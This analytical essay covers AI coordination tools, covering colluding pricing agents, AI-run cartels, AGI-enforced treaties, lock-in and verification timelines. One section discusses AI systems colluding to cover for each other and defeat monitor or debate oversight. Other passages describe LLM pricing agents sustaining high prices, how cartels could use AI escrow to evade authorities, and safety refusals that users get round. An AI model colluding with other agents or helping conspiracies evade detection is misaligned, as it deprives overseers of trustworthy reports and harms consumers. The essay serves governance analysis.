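How a seller deploys a model can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), two sellers competed in a market where the cheaper seller won all the customers. Agents that read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries and revised their pricing every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price when they competed with each other. Bichler and colleagues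 conclude that checking an agent's instructions and underlying model is not enough.

Telling the agents not to collude may not work either. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions, but Lee reports an experiment in which a written prohibition failed and outside enforcement succeeded. The law is also poorly suited to such cases because it generally requires an agreement, and these sellers never made one.

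### What the tools would add

Unlike the sellers in all those experiments, members of a cartel with AI delegates, inspectors and self-executing contracts wouldn't have to guess what their rivals would do.

In Lee's market, such a cartel would need only a small deposit from each seller. When all four sellers charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 a period. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each. A deposit equal to one period's cartel profit would therefore be enough to deter a price cut, if the others noticed within a period. Courts won't enforce a price-fixing contract, but a program holding the deposits could. An AI inspector could check for secret discounts without showing any seller the others' accounts. Their explicit agreement would be illegal, but the authorities would have to find it.

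Forethought also worries about crime rings and coup plots. A plotter's most dangerous moment is often the first approach to a possible ally. If a plotter sounds out 20 officers and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Forethought describes a "background networking" service in which AI helpers search private profiles for people who want compatible things and introduce them. A service that disclosed an interest only when both people had registered it would remove much of the plotter's risk.

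Police could register false interests with a service that matches people by their private wishes, as they already pose as criminals online. The operator could also screen for dangerous requests, but would then have to read everyone's wishes. Forethought considers this trade-off hard, because open profiles make surveillance easier while sealing them makes collusion easier, and does not claim to have solved it.

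### Agents that cover for each other

AI systems could also collude against the people they work for. Some safety methods have one AI system watch another, or have two systems debate so that each exposes the other's errors. These methods fail if the systems protect each other instead.

Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency with this danger in mind. In their experiments, agents generally cooperated more when they were more transparent to each other. Two rivals seeking an agreement would welcome that, but an overseer who relies on one agent to report another would want the agents to know less about each other. The researchers therefore treat what agents can learn about each other as something the designer should control.

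If rival companies make their models easy for each other's models to read to support a safety agreement, they may also help the models collude against both companies. The companies could reduce this risk by giving the information to human inspectors or to a separate, short program, and keeping it from the agents that are supposed to monitor one another.

### Why small groups may gain first

Suppose four firms raise a price so that ten million customers each lose 5 a year. If the firms capture all 50 million and split it equally, each gains 12.5 million, more than enough to pay for lawyers, software and computing time. No customer would rationally spend more than 5 to stop them, and each would rather someone else did the work. Each firm also knows who the other three are and what they all want.

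Forethought notes that small cliques with clear interests can act together more easily, and that tyrants have often restricted people's ability to form networks for this reason. It also expects commercial users to adopt the tools before governments and the wider public. Some of the tools need a lot of computing, which would favour wealthy users, especially if they also had better delegates.

Small groups already coordinate fairly well, so easier coordination may make the most difference to large groups, which can hardly coordinate at all. But small groups could benefit first. A cartel could start using a negotiating agent tomorrow, whereas ten million customers need a trusted common platform and some way to deal with free-riders. The danger is greatest before the large groups catch up, particularly if a coalition could use that time to make its advantage permanent.

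### Can designers favour defence?

In response to these risks, Forethought proposes speeding up only "defence-favoured" tools, those that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone exploit others. It argues that the benefits are very large and include helping people organise against cartels and plotters. It also thinks somebody will build coordination tools anyway, so careful people who start early can influence which versions appear and how soon everybody gets them.

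Forethought sees little potential for misuse in transparent facilitation or in widely available "charter tech", which analyses constitutions and company rules to predict how people might abuse them. Wide availability matters because someone planning to take over an institution could use the same analysis to find its weak points.

Forethought says it isn't yet confident which tools qualify and hasn't seen a convincing analysis from anyone else. The tools discussed here are hard to sort because the same tool can serve good and bad agreements. A confidential inspector that lets two states verify a treaty would also let four firms verify a cartel, and escrow software would work equally well for both. Public records are better at separating the two, because a cartel, unlike a treaty, usually can't survive publication. But an agreement's terms can be published without the evidence used to verify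 it, and a cartel would use a version of the tool that published neither.

The strongest objection to relying on design is that building a careful version of these tools does not prevent someone else from making a careless copy, if the tools are close to inevitable, as Forethought believes. Negotiating agents, sealed machines and programs that hold deposits are general-purpose technologies, and anyone with a capable open model could remove a filter that blocks requests to help a cartel.

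In the pricing experiments, Bichler and colleagues got high or competitive prices depending on what the agents saw and how often they acted, which suggests that design matters. But sellers make those design choices, and they profit from high prices. Regulators would therefore have to set conditions on how companies use the tools, such as limits on sharing price data, and check the resulting prices as well as the software. Such rules could work against firms that operate openly, but would do little to stop a conspiracy that hides its use of the tools.

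## Do these tools avoid lock-in or create it?

AI tools that make cooperation easier could let rivals restrain one another now and change the terms later. But a tool that makes an agreement firm enough to stop a race may also make it too firm to revise. Lock-in requires only a sharp narrowing of the range of likely futures, which a voluntary treaty could cause just as a dictator could.

### How a treaty could become permanent

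In an AGI-enforced treaty, AI systems with at least human-level ability apply and uphold the terms. According to Forethought, two countries could make such a treaty last indefinitely in four steps, some of which a single dominant institution would also take.

1. The countries train an AI system to understand the treaty and to make enforcing it its goal.
2. They give it power. The system might command the relevant forces itself. Alternatively, all military and police AIs in both countries might obey the treaty, consult the system in disputes and stop anyone from building forces that don't obey.
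3. They store copies of the original in many places, and restart it from time to time to check that the working versions still pursue the same goal.
4. Each country verifies that the other's military and police AIs really are loyal to the treaty.

A constitution inside one country does not need the mutual checks. Forethought thinks these checks would be possible in principle once interpretability research lets people understand an AGI's weights clearly. Inspectors are far from that today, and they would also have to find every military system, including any kept secret.

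*AGI and Lock-in* also describes ways to keep the treaty's meaning from drifting. Its keepers could run several copies of the original model, brief each one differently, and let them argue before they rule on a hard case. They could also settle questions by majority vote. If each of nine judges had a 5 per cent chance of drifting, independently of the others, a majority would go wrong about once in 30,000 cases. Copies of one model would share many faults, so the real error rate would be higher. If some argument kept leading the judges astray, a cautious institution could keep it from them, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology. That might prevent anyone from discovering that the treaty's terms were a mistake.

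According to the same paper, one attraction of armed AI systems is that rivals with different values could jointly design them to embody a compromise, which would solve the rivals' commitment problem. These systems would make the compromise believable, but they could also make it permanent.

Nor does a treaty have to start out permanent. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for leaders who are secure for ten years, use those years to secure twenty more, and then forty. Suppose their chance of losing control is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance that they never lose control is then

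0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 81 per cent.

If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every period, they would be certain to lose control eventually. Signatories who strengthened their monitoring at each renewal could follow the same path without ever deciding to make the treaty permanent.

### What an exit clause costs

The obvious safeguard is a right to leave, but that right brings back the fear the treaty was supposed to remove. Suppose A and B agree to keep their safety tests, and the payoffs from the safety-test game are counted monthly. Each side gets 3 while both comply and 1 in an open race. If one side is ahead, the leader gets 5 and the laggard 0. Either can withdraw on six months' notice. A lawfully spends the treaty years buying chips and writing code, and is ready to race the day its notice runs out. B needs 18 months from the day A gives notice to catch up.

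A's lead lasts 12 months, the catch-up time minus the notice period. During that year A earns 2 a month more than under the treaty, or 24 in all. Once B catches up, A earns 2 a month less than under the treaty, so A ends up worse off only if the race continues for more than another year. If a year's lead is enough to win for good, A never takes those losses. B can work this out, so it prepares too, and both suffer much of the harm of the race they had agreed to avoid.

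An 18-month notice period would remove the lead, so a side that left would get 1 a month instead of 3. A credible promise therefore has to last at least as long as a rival needs to catch up, but not forever. At any moment, each side would be giving up its freedom for only the next 18 months.

The catch-up time may not stay at 18 months. Forethought expects that if AI systems speed up their own development, even a small lead could soon become decisive. No notice period would then be long enough, and B could trust only an irrevocable promise. Credibility and revisability therefore conflict most where the stakes are highest. Long notice also fails when a change in strength doesn't depend on preparation, as in the ten-year example, where B feared A's coming surge.

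Agreements can also be made to expire, though this has different problems. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals in stages, the first covering only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is a precedent, providing for a review after 30 years partly because the signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. But the side that is stronger at renewal will get better terms, and both may start racing for position as the date approaches. In the safety-test game, neither side has a reason to keep the test in the last month. Both know this, so the threat of retaliation can't deter either from dropping the test the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Real governments may not reason that far ahead, and a rolling notice period avoids the problem because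 it has no known last month.

If every change to an agreement needs both sides' consent, neither side can escape it alone or gain a head start. They can still drop a term that hurts both of them, or one that hurts one side more than it helps the other, provided the side it hurts compensates the other. But each side has a veto, so whoever benefits from an outdated term can demand a lot in return for giving it up.

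*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a milder mechanism than an armed enforcer. A state's AI agents would follow its instructions but refuse any that would breach a designated treaty. Even so, the paper suggests states could make "nearly irrevocable" commitments this way, for example to share the benefits of AI with countries that lag behind. It leaves open when such treaties should allow withdrawal, reservations or partial amendments, and judges today's agents too brittle for this use. A government could also replace its treaty-following agents with others, so its commitment would be only as firm as its rivals' ability to check which agents it uses.

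Two powers could instead try to make a deal that neither would gain by leaving. In a scheme Forethought describes, they would grow at the same pace and retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each side can see the other's strength, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union stayed vulnerable to each other. An AI version might leave each side able to disable the other's systems. The parties could still revise such a deal, because only their own interests hold it together, but Forethought worries that one of them could secretly build a decisive technology.

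### Binding people who never signed

Even if the signatories solve these problems between themselves, competitors outside the deal may gain whatever its members give up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a halt to progress towards AI far beyond human ability. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

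Their draft would therefore affect more than two governments. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for any above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. The coalition would attract other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and pressure reluctant ones with sanctions.

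The *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, describes what would happen if that failed. The draft acknowledges a right to conduct narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Members must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban against non-members, but they are not obliged to enforce it themselves.

A coalition that must prevent anyone from developing superintelligence needs powers similar to those of an entrenched institution, because much of their work is the same. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, a dominant institution would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength, or leaving its territory to settle in space.

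Scher and colleagues want the halt to last only until people can develop such AI safely, though that might take decades, and their draft agreement leaves existing AI in use. They concede that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the present course creates more. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs it. Scher and colleagues think limiting the number of parties needed to change the agreement keeps it flexible. That makes the terms easier for council members to revise, but not for a country outside the council whose data centres the terms restrict.

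Many agreements don't need powers to coerce outsiders. Two companies that share the results of safety tests lose little if a third refuses to join. But if they agree to slow down, the third gains on them every month, and without enforcement the deal can last only until the third catches up. An agreement to limit competition therefore needs more coercion the closer behind the outsiders are and the more they gain by ignoring it.

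### Who gets a say

A voluntary agreement leaves its parties better off than they expected to be without it, but how well they would have done without it depends on their power. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that the result of any bargain depends heavily on how power is distributed and on what happens if talks fail.

Forethought gives the example of a contest for dominance between the United States and China in which the winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Both value proportional gains equally, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. With even odds, either would accept a deal that guaranteed it more than 100 units instead of competing. If the United States has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it will accept nothing below about 3,980 units, while China will accept anything above 2.5.

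Both would then gain from a treaty that gave China 10 units out of 10,000. Both would also gain from an even split, because 5,000 is more than either side's minimum. Better negotiators and stronger commitments would make either treaty possible without favouring the fairer one.

Equal rights at the start don't solve this. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A good AI delegate might have told the sellers what their vouchers could later be worth, but that wouldn't have met the needs of families who had to have the money right away.

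A deal can affect beings who cannot bargain over it. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organise to resist. Designers might create digital minds that never object to servitude, or even enjoy it. People who don't yet exist can't ask for better terms. A delegate could represent them, but living people would have to write its instructions, and their own interests could shape what it asked for. These omissions matter most in a long agreement, because eventually nobody living under it will have signed it.

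### Trade between different values

Living people can represent some of those who are absent by paying to protect them. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave two people with different moral views both thinking that the world is better or that they have met their obligations more fully. For instance, one person might start recycling if another stops littering.

Suppose that treating digital workers better would cost the majority 1 unit, and that a minority would pay up to 3 units for it. Any payment between 1 and 3 leaves both groups better off, and the workers benefit without taking part. But a minority with only half a unit to spend can't make the offer, however strongly it feels, so the workers' protection depends on the wealth of their sympathisers.

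Forethought expects the largest gains from bargaining where people want different things. Suppose most people want a familiar kind of flourishing society, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible across the universe. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second could take all the other galaxies within reach, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. A single constitution written by either group might give the other almost nothing. This is one of the best arguments for bargaining over entrenching one group's values, and it explains why someone unsure which values are right might want several to survive.

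The gains from trade shrink when the parties' aims are too similar. Two people who want to use the same resources to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The same is true of two groups that each want as many resources as possible for incompatible purposes. Majorities may also ban what minorities value, and threats could destroy much of what trade creates.

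A division of the galaxies could be permanent. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever received one at the start could hold it indefinitely. Forethought also expects superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible. Groups could then make deals without trusting each other, but they could still bind themselves to the wrong terms. Trade could therefore preserve many values while fixing each group's share of the future.

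### What the tools rest on

Many of the tools replace trust in a rival with trust in somebody else. Attestation relies on a chipmaker to guard its keys, an AI arbitrator relies on courts to uphold its rulings, and an AI inspector relies on the laboratory that trained it. Even Forethought's proposal for settling private bets about the future asks the parties to choose an AI model from a developer they both roughly trust.

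The law also limits what the tools can do. According to Forethought, courts in most common-law countries would not enforce a promise to hand over income from a contract that does not yet exist. For agreements between states, *Treaty-Following AI* identifies a gap in the rules on who is responsible when an AI agent breaks a treaty. An agent might reason that the treaty does not bind it, since it is neither a party nor an official. The states could close that loophole by naming their agents in the treaty or by accepting responsibility for what the agents do.

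Tools that make cooperation easier still depend on existing institutions, and may strengthen them. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose relies on only a few firms being able to make advanced chips, and they warn that robust monitoring may become impossible if more firms gain that ability. Signatories would therefore have a reason to keep chipmaking concentrated and to treat a new factory outside the agreement as a danger. They might protect that concentration for decades, even though nobody had set out to entrench it.

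But these tools' dependence on people is also a safeguard. As long as a treaty works through courts, factories and laboratories that people run, those people can refuse to carry it out. An AGI-enforced treaty with its own loyal workforce would remove that check, so the safeguard weakens as the tools become more self-sufficient.

### Competition can also close off the future

Refusing to make binding deals would not necessarily prevent lock-in. One side might win the race and make its victory permanent. Values might also stop changing without anyone arranging it. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests this could happen once there are no major technologies left to invent, people no longer die of old age, and AI systems can serve any goal equally well.

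The paper also points out that if society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 1 per cent a year, the chance within a century is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

An agreement that cut the yearly risk of lock-in to 0.2 per cent would reduce the risk over a century to about 18 per cent. Keeping the risk near zero for ever would require something very stable, such as a lasting ban on any group seizing permanent control. Preventing other forms of lock-in might therefore require locking in at least that rule.

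Supporters of easier cooperation can also point to the value of having several powers. If two great powers share the future, people can compare their systems, trade across them, and perhaps move between them. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether several undying institutions with conflicting values would keep fighting, with natural selection determining which survived. That could happen if attack remained easier than defence, and it would bring back the competitive erosion that the agreements were supposed to prevent. If defence were much easier, the institutions could survive side by side, but their starting shares might never change.

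Some safeguards can limit the damage from a bad deal. Forethought suggests a clause that would cancel a deal if an agreed future AI model judged it poorly conceived given what people knew when they signed. It also suggests capping how much anyone can promise away. If nobody could commit more than 10 per cent of their eventual claim on new resources, they could lose at most that much by signing a bad deal. The cap seems more reliable, because the clause depends on the future model's judgement, and the parties would have to agree in advance on who could train it. Neither would protect outsiders unless the agreement gave them a way to object.

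### When the difference is real

Easy cooperation is fundamentally different from entrenchment when the people living under an agreement, including those who arrived after it began, can still end or change it without defeating whoever enforces it. This matters more than how advanced the tools are.

An agreement between two AI companies to run the same safety test for a year easily avoids lock-in. Either company can leave by forfeiting a deposit, a court can strike the deal down, and a newcomer can ignore it. A treaty in which two states limit their largest training runs could also avoid lock-in, provided the notice period for withdrawal is longer than any head start a departing state could gain, and only mild pressure on outsiders is needed. The treaty moves closer to lock-in each time the signatories extend its enforcement to countries that have no say in its terms, or make their inspectors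 harder to dismiss.

Forethought considers a case where two states jointly build an AI-controlled force that can defeat either of them. Human attempts at a world police faced the problem that any force strong enough to enforce a treaty would also be the most valuable one to capture. Forethought thinks a jointly designed AI force might be tamper-proof and easy to verify. But nobody could overrule a force that nobody can capture, even if the treaty turned out to be wrong. If the force imposes fixed terms on everybody and only the founders can amend them, their agreement has led to entrenchment.

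*AGI and Lock-in* describes a middle course, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The AI force would enforce the outcome of each new vote instead of the founders' terms. Building such an institution would take many of the same techniques as locking in a particular set of values, and the rules about who may vote would be as hard to change as any constitution.

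## Would the tools arrive in time?

Coordination tools can change rivals' decisions only if the tools work and the rivals trust them before deciding. An inspector that could have verified a limit on training runs is no help to two states that have already raced past the limit. Getting the tools ready in time is hard because building them is only the first stage. Baker and colleagues recommend that researchers develop and pilot a verification method, then have the best available hackers attack it, and only then manufacture it in quantity. Governments then have to agree to use it. Each stage has to wait for the one before, so late funding cannot make up all the lost time.

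### How ready each tool is

Forethought ranks six coordination tools by how achievable they are with present technology. From most to least achievable, they are AI facilitation, negotiation, arbitration, matchmaking between people who want compatible things, oversight of public institutions, and confidential monitoring between parties that don't trust each other, which is the tool rival states need most.

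Forethought gives no dates, but Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce each verification method. Their estimates are in the last column of the table.

| Tool | What works now | What is missing | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI facilitators | Group statements that people prefer to an amateur mediator's; services such as Chord | Protection against participants who lie or plant instructions | No estimate, but largely feasible already |
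| AI delegates and mediators | Small trades and simulated markets | Security for high stakes, and loyalty to what the principal really wants | No estimate |
| AI arbitrators | Basic versions of most steps | Sound judgement, handling of physical evidence, proof of neutrality, backing from courts | No estimate |
| Programs that read each other's code | Short programs written for the purpose | Useful proofs about large neural networks | No estimate |
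| Escrow run by code | Swaps of digital assets | Trustworthy reports of events outside the ledger | No estimate |
| Whistleblower schemes, interviews, chip registers and inspections | Precedents, many from arms control | Access to people and sites | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Existing network equipment | Agreed limits, and cameras to enforce them | Under 1 year |
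| Secure processors added to existing chips | Designs | Testing, mass production and fitting | 1–3 years |
| New chips that both sides trust | Some security features in current chips | Tested designs, and time to replace older chips | 2–5 years |
| AI inspectors | A pilot between partners | Reliability, and a sealed machine that rivals trust | 1–4 years |
| AI systems that refuse to break treaties | Refusals that determined users can get round | Robust training, and proof that a rival used it | 1 to perhaps 100 years |

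Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures. They also assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks, an assumption they call very optimistic. Baker and colleagues decline to give a date for AI inspectors because it is unclear when AI systems will be reliable enough.

The estimates date from November 2024, but the political will has not arrived, so for most of the technical methods the estimated time has hardly begun to run. A June 2026 paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, gives a schematic design for a device that would record all the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers a scheme in which several states would have to approve a large training run cryptographically before it could start, and reports that no prototype exists.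 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain research, some of which are not ready to use. According to the essay *can hardware save us from software*, the company Earendil is working on hardware that would destroy itself if anyone tampered with it, but governance mechanisms built into hardware are not yet ready to deploy.

Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for FlexHEG, a secure-processor design, and between $2 million and $10 million expected in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more broadly. Most of the research problems on their list were getting little or no work in early 2025.

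Some measures become harder or less effective the later they start. Each month without a chip register adds chips that somebody will later have to find. Delay is worse for securing model weights, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Scher and Thiergart therefore list strong security for weights among the measures that must begin early, and warn that it may be the only chance to monitor how people use a model after training.

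### How fast AI is moving

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon on its largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase every year. If the trend held through a two-year verification programme, the time horizon would grow a hundredfold, from 27 hours to 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. On the same trend, the secure processors in the table would face AI systems with horizons 10 to 1,000 times longer than those of the systems their designers had tested them against. Scher and Thiergart expect few of their methods to withstand superintelligent AI.

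The rate looks solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If the doubling time is within 10 per cent of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow by a factor of between 67 and 170 over two years. The horizons themselves are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, but at the current rate that is only about four months of progress.

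A bigger reason for caution is that METR's time horizon is mostly based on tasks with answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI arbitrators and inspectors would need this kind of judgement, so they may lag well behind the headline trend.

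AI is also speeding up its own development. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, which would give verification some of the time it needs.

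Forecasters who have seen much the same evidence still disagree by more than a decade. Three pieces that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026 cover most of the range: his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the interview *Paul Christiano* and the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen | A 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down |
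| Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, an AI researcher | About a 20% chance of the same explosion before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation |

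If governments began a two-year programme now and finished it at the end of 2028, the tools would have about an 80 per cent chance of being ready before the intelligence explosion on Erdil's figures. On Kokotajlo's, they would more likely than not be too late. Even Erdil's figures somewhat overstate the chance that the tools would arrive in time, because states would have to decide whether to race well before the explosion, and the programme has not begun.

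### How fast institutions are moving

Diplomacy can be slow. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts now have two years to draft a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. If METR's trend continues, AI time horizons would grow a hundredfold in those two years.

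A few companies under one government can move much faster. In September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By December, six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). That schedule allows about three months between signing the accord and hiring auditors, less than one doubling. However, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after the auditors start. Auditors who answer to companies in one country also give a rival government no evidence it could rely on.

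In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had, on its own, delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

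The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay of its large run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Anthropic kept finding better methods through smaller-scale research while the large run waited. It gave up weeks of its lead for a few days of general delay, much as a company does when it keeps a safety test that its rival skips.

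Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests this rule in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In the model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly less capable.

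A waiting rule therefore seems to gain more time than a one-off training delay, probably because it applies to every new model. But 126 days is about a third of the minimum of one extra year that Amodei had earlier hoped for, and it would not be long enough even to develop a secure processor.

### Can AI hurry its own tools along?

Faster AI progress may also speed up work on coordination. AI has already made it practical to write proofs for more than a hundred software libraries, and Baker and colleagues note that it could do the same for proofs about the hardware in verification devices. AI can also test a prototype with thousands of attacks before a hostile state has a chance to attack it.

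AI cannot shorten every stage, though. For secure processors fitted beside existing chips, Scher and Thiergart allow one to two years for development and another year for mass production and installation. If AI made development four times faster, the longer estimate would fall from three years to eighteen months. Even if development were instant, production and installation would still take a year, and time horizons would grow tenfold in that year. AI companies face fewer such delays, since they can use a better training method on chips they already own. When AI speeds up research on both sides, verification is likely to fall further behind unless the AI companies slow down.

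Building trust in an AI arbitrator would also take time. Forethought suggests running one alongside ordinary arbitrations for comparison, with only the human decision counting. The AI would have to decide about 300 cases in a row correctly to show with 95 per cent confidence that it errs in fewer than 1 in 100, because 0.99^300 ≈ 5 per cent. An online marketplace could produce that many disputes in a day, but two nuclear powers might not in a century. A good record in disputes over late parcels is weak evidence of how the arbitrator would judge a breach of an arms treaty.

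Forethought predicts that diplomats will probably adopt the tools later than businesses, although the stakes in diplomacy may be much higher. Businesses will pay for quicker negotiation and cheaper arbitration because they keep the savings. Confidential monitoring needs a large upfront investment but benefits everyone, so Forethought thinks it will need government or philanthropic money. Continuous AI oversight of public agencies would probably also need new laws, which the agencies might resist.

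The internet shows that a technology that could improve coordination may not do so. In 1980, a description of the internet would have sounded like a bigger step towards sensible collective decisions than a description of a chatbot. Early users did cooperate surprisingly well, through shared etiquette and personal reputation. Later, companies tuned their services to hold people's attention, found that anger held it, and made some kinds of cooperation harder. AI developers face similar commercial pressure, and some models have already learned to flatter their users, which would make them worse mediators.

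Two differences give some hope. Few people control advanced AI, and many of them worry about its dangers in a way that the heads of social media companies did not worry about theirs. Also, the tools that need millions of users, such as facilitation, could run on existing models. Much stronger models are needed only for tools with a handful of users, such as inspection of AI laboratories. This second difference matters more, because society as a whole does not have to adopt the most advanced tools. It would not help, though, if AI improved too quickly for even a handful of governments to keep up.

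### Bargains that cannot wait

Delay can also rule out some bargains, whether or not AI becomes dangerous. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards.

Suppose again that the United States and China contest 10,000 units of resources, that the loser keeps 1, and that both value proportional gains equally. The likely winner will concede less as the outcome becomes more certain.

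| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Most that could be left for China |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 |
| 99.9% | 9,908 | 92 |

In the last three rows, China would accept almost any deal, so an agreement is still possible. But the range of possible deals has shrunk from nearly everything to about 1 per cent of the total. If the uncertainty is resolved quickly, perhaps because one country automates AI research first, the most generous deals could disappear within months.

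Forethought describes two other kinds of early deal. A less risk-averse party can insure a more cautious one against the future turning out much poorer than expected. People who care most about having resources if a particular moral view proves correct can trade away influence in cases where it proves wrong. The second kind would need an AI arbiter that both sides trusted to decide whether the view was correct.

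Early deals would therefore have to be made before the tools to enforce them are ready. A reader of the essay objected that it is dangerous to assume the deals would be honoured, since powerful parties have often broken their word once they no longer needed the other side. Forethought itself says that agreements between great powers will probably need AI-enabled monitoring and enforcement, which for rival states is among the least mature of the tools. Its proposed safeguards, such as requiring people to show that they understand a deal before signing it, protect against unwise deals but would not stop a party from breaking its commitments later.

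One way round this is to limit early agreements to what each side can already check. Two states could agree now to count their chips, build a jointly trusted data centre, and start talks on dividing resources once the centre works. This would keep the larger bargain open only if the talks began while the outcome was still in doubt. Such a start has some support. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

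### Could temporary institutions bridge the gap?

Temporary rules could hold back a race until better tools are ready. Scher and Thiergart think the methods that could be ready in under a year would be enough to verify many agreements, if states accepted the intrusion. In an emergency, states could disconnect AI chips from the power supply.

Any such arrangement has to last until the better tools are ready, which would take one to three years for secure processors and up to five for new chips. A purely American slowdown might not last that long. Amodei estimates that leading American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a complete American halt would use up the lead before the first secure processors were in place.

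*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) still treats domestic rules as a possible good first step towards international ones. The paper points out that slower American progress would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. The American lead would last longer than 6 to 12 months, but it is hard to say by how much.

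Lifland goes further than Amodei and argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build the most powerful systems first. The disagreement depends on whether China would match American restraint, which neither can know without a serious attempt to negotiate.

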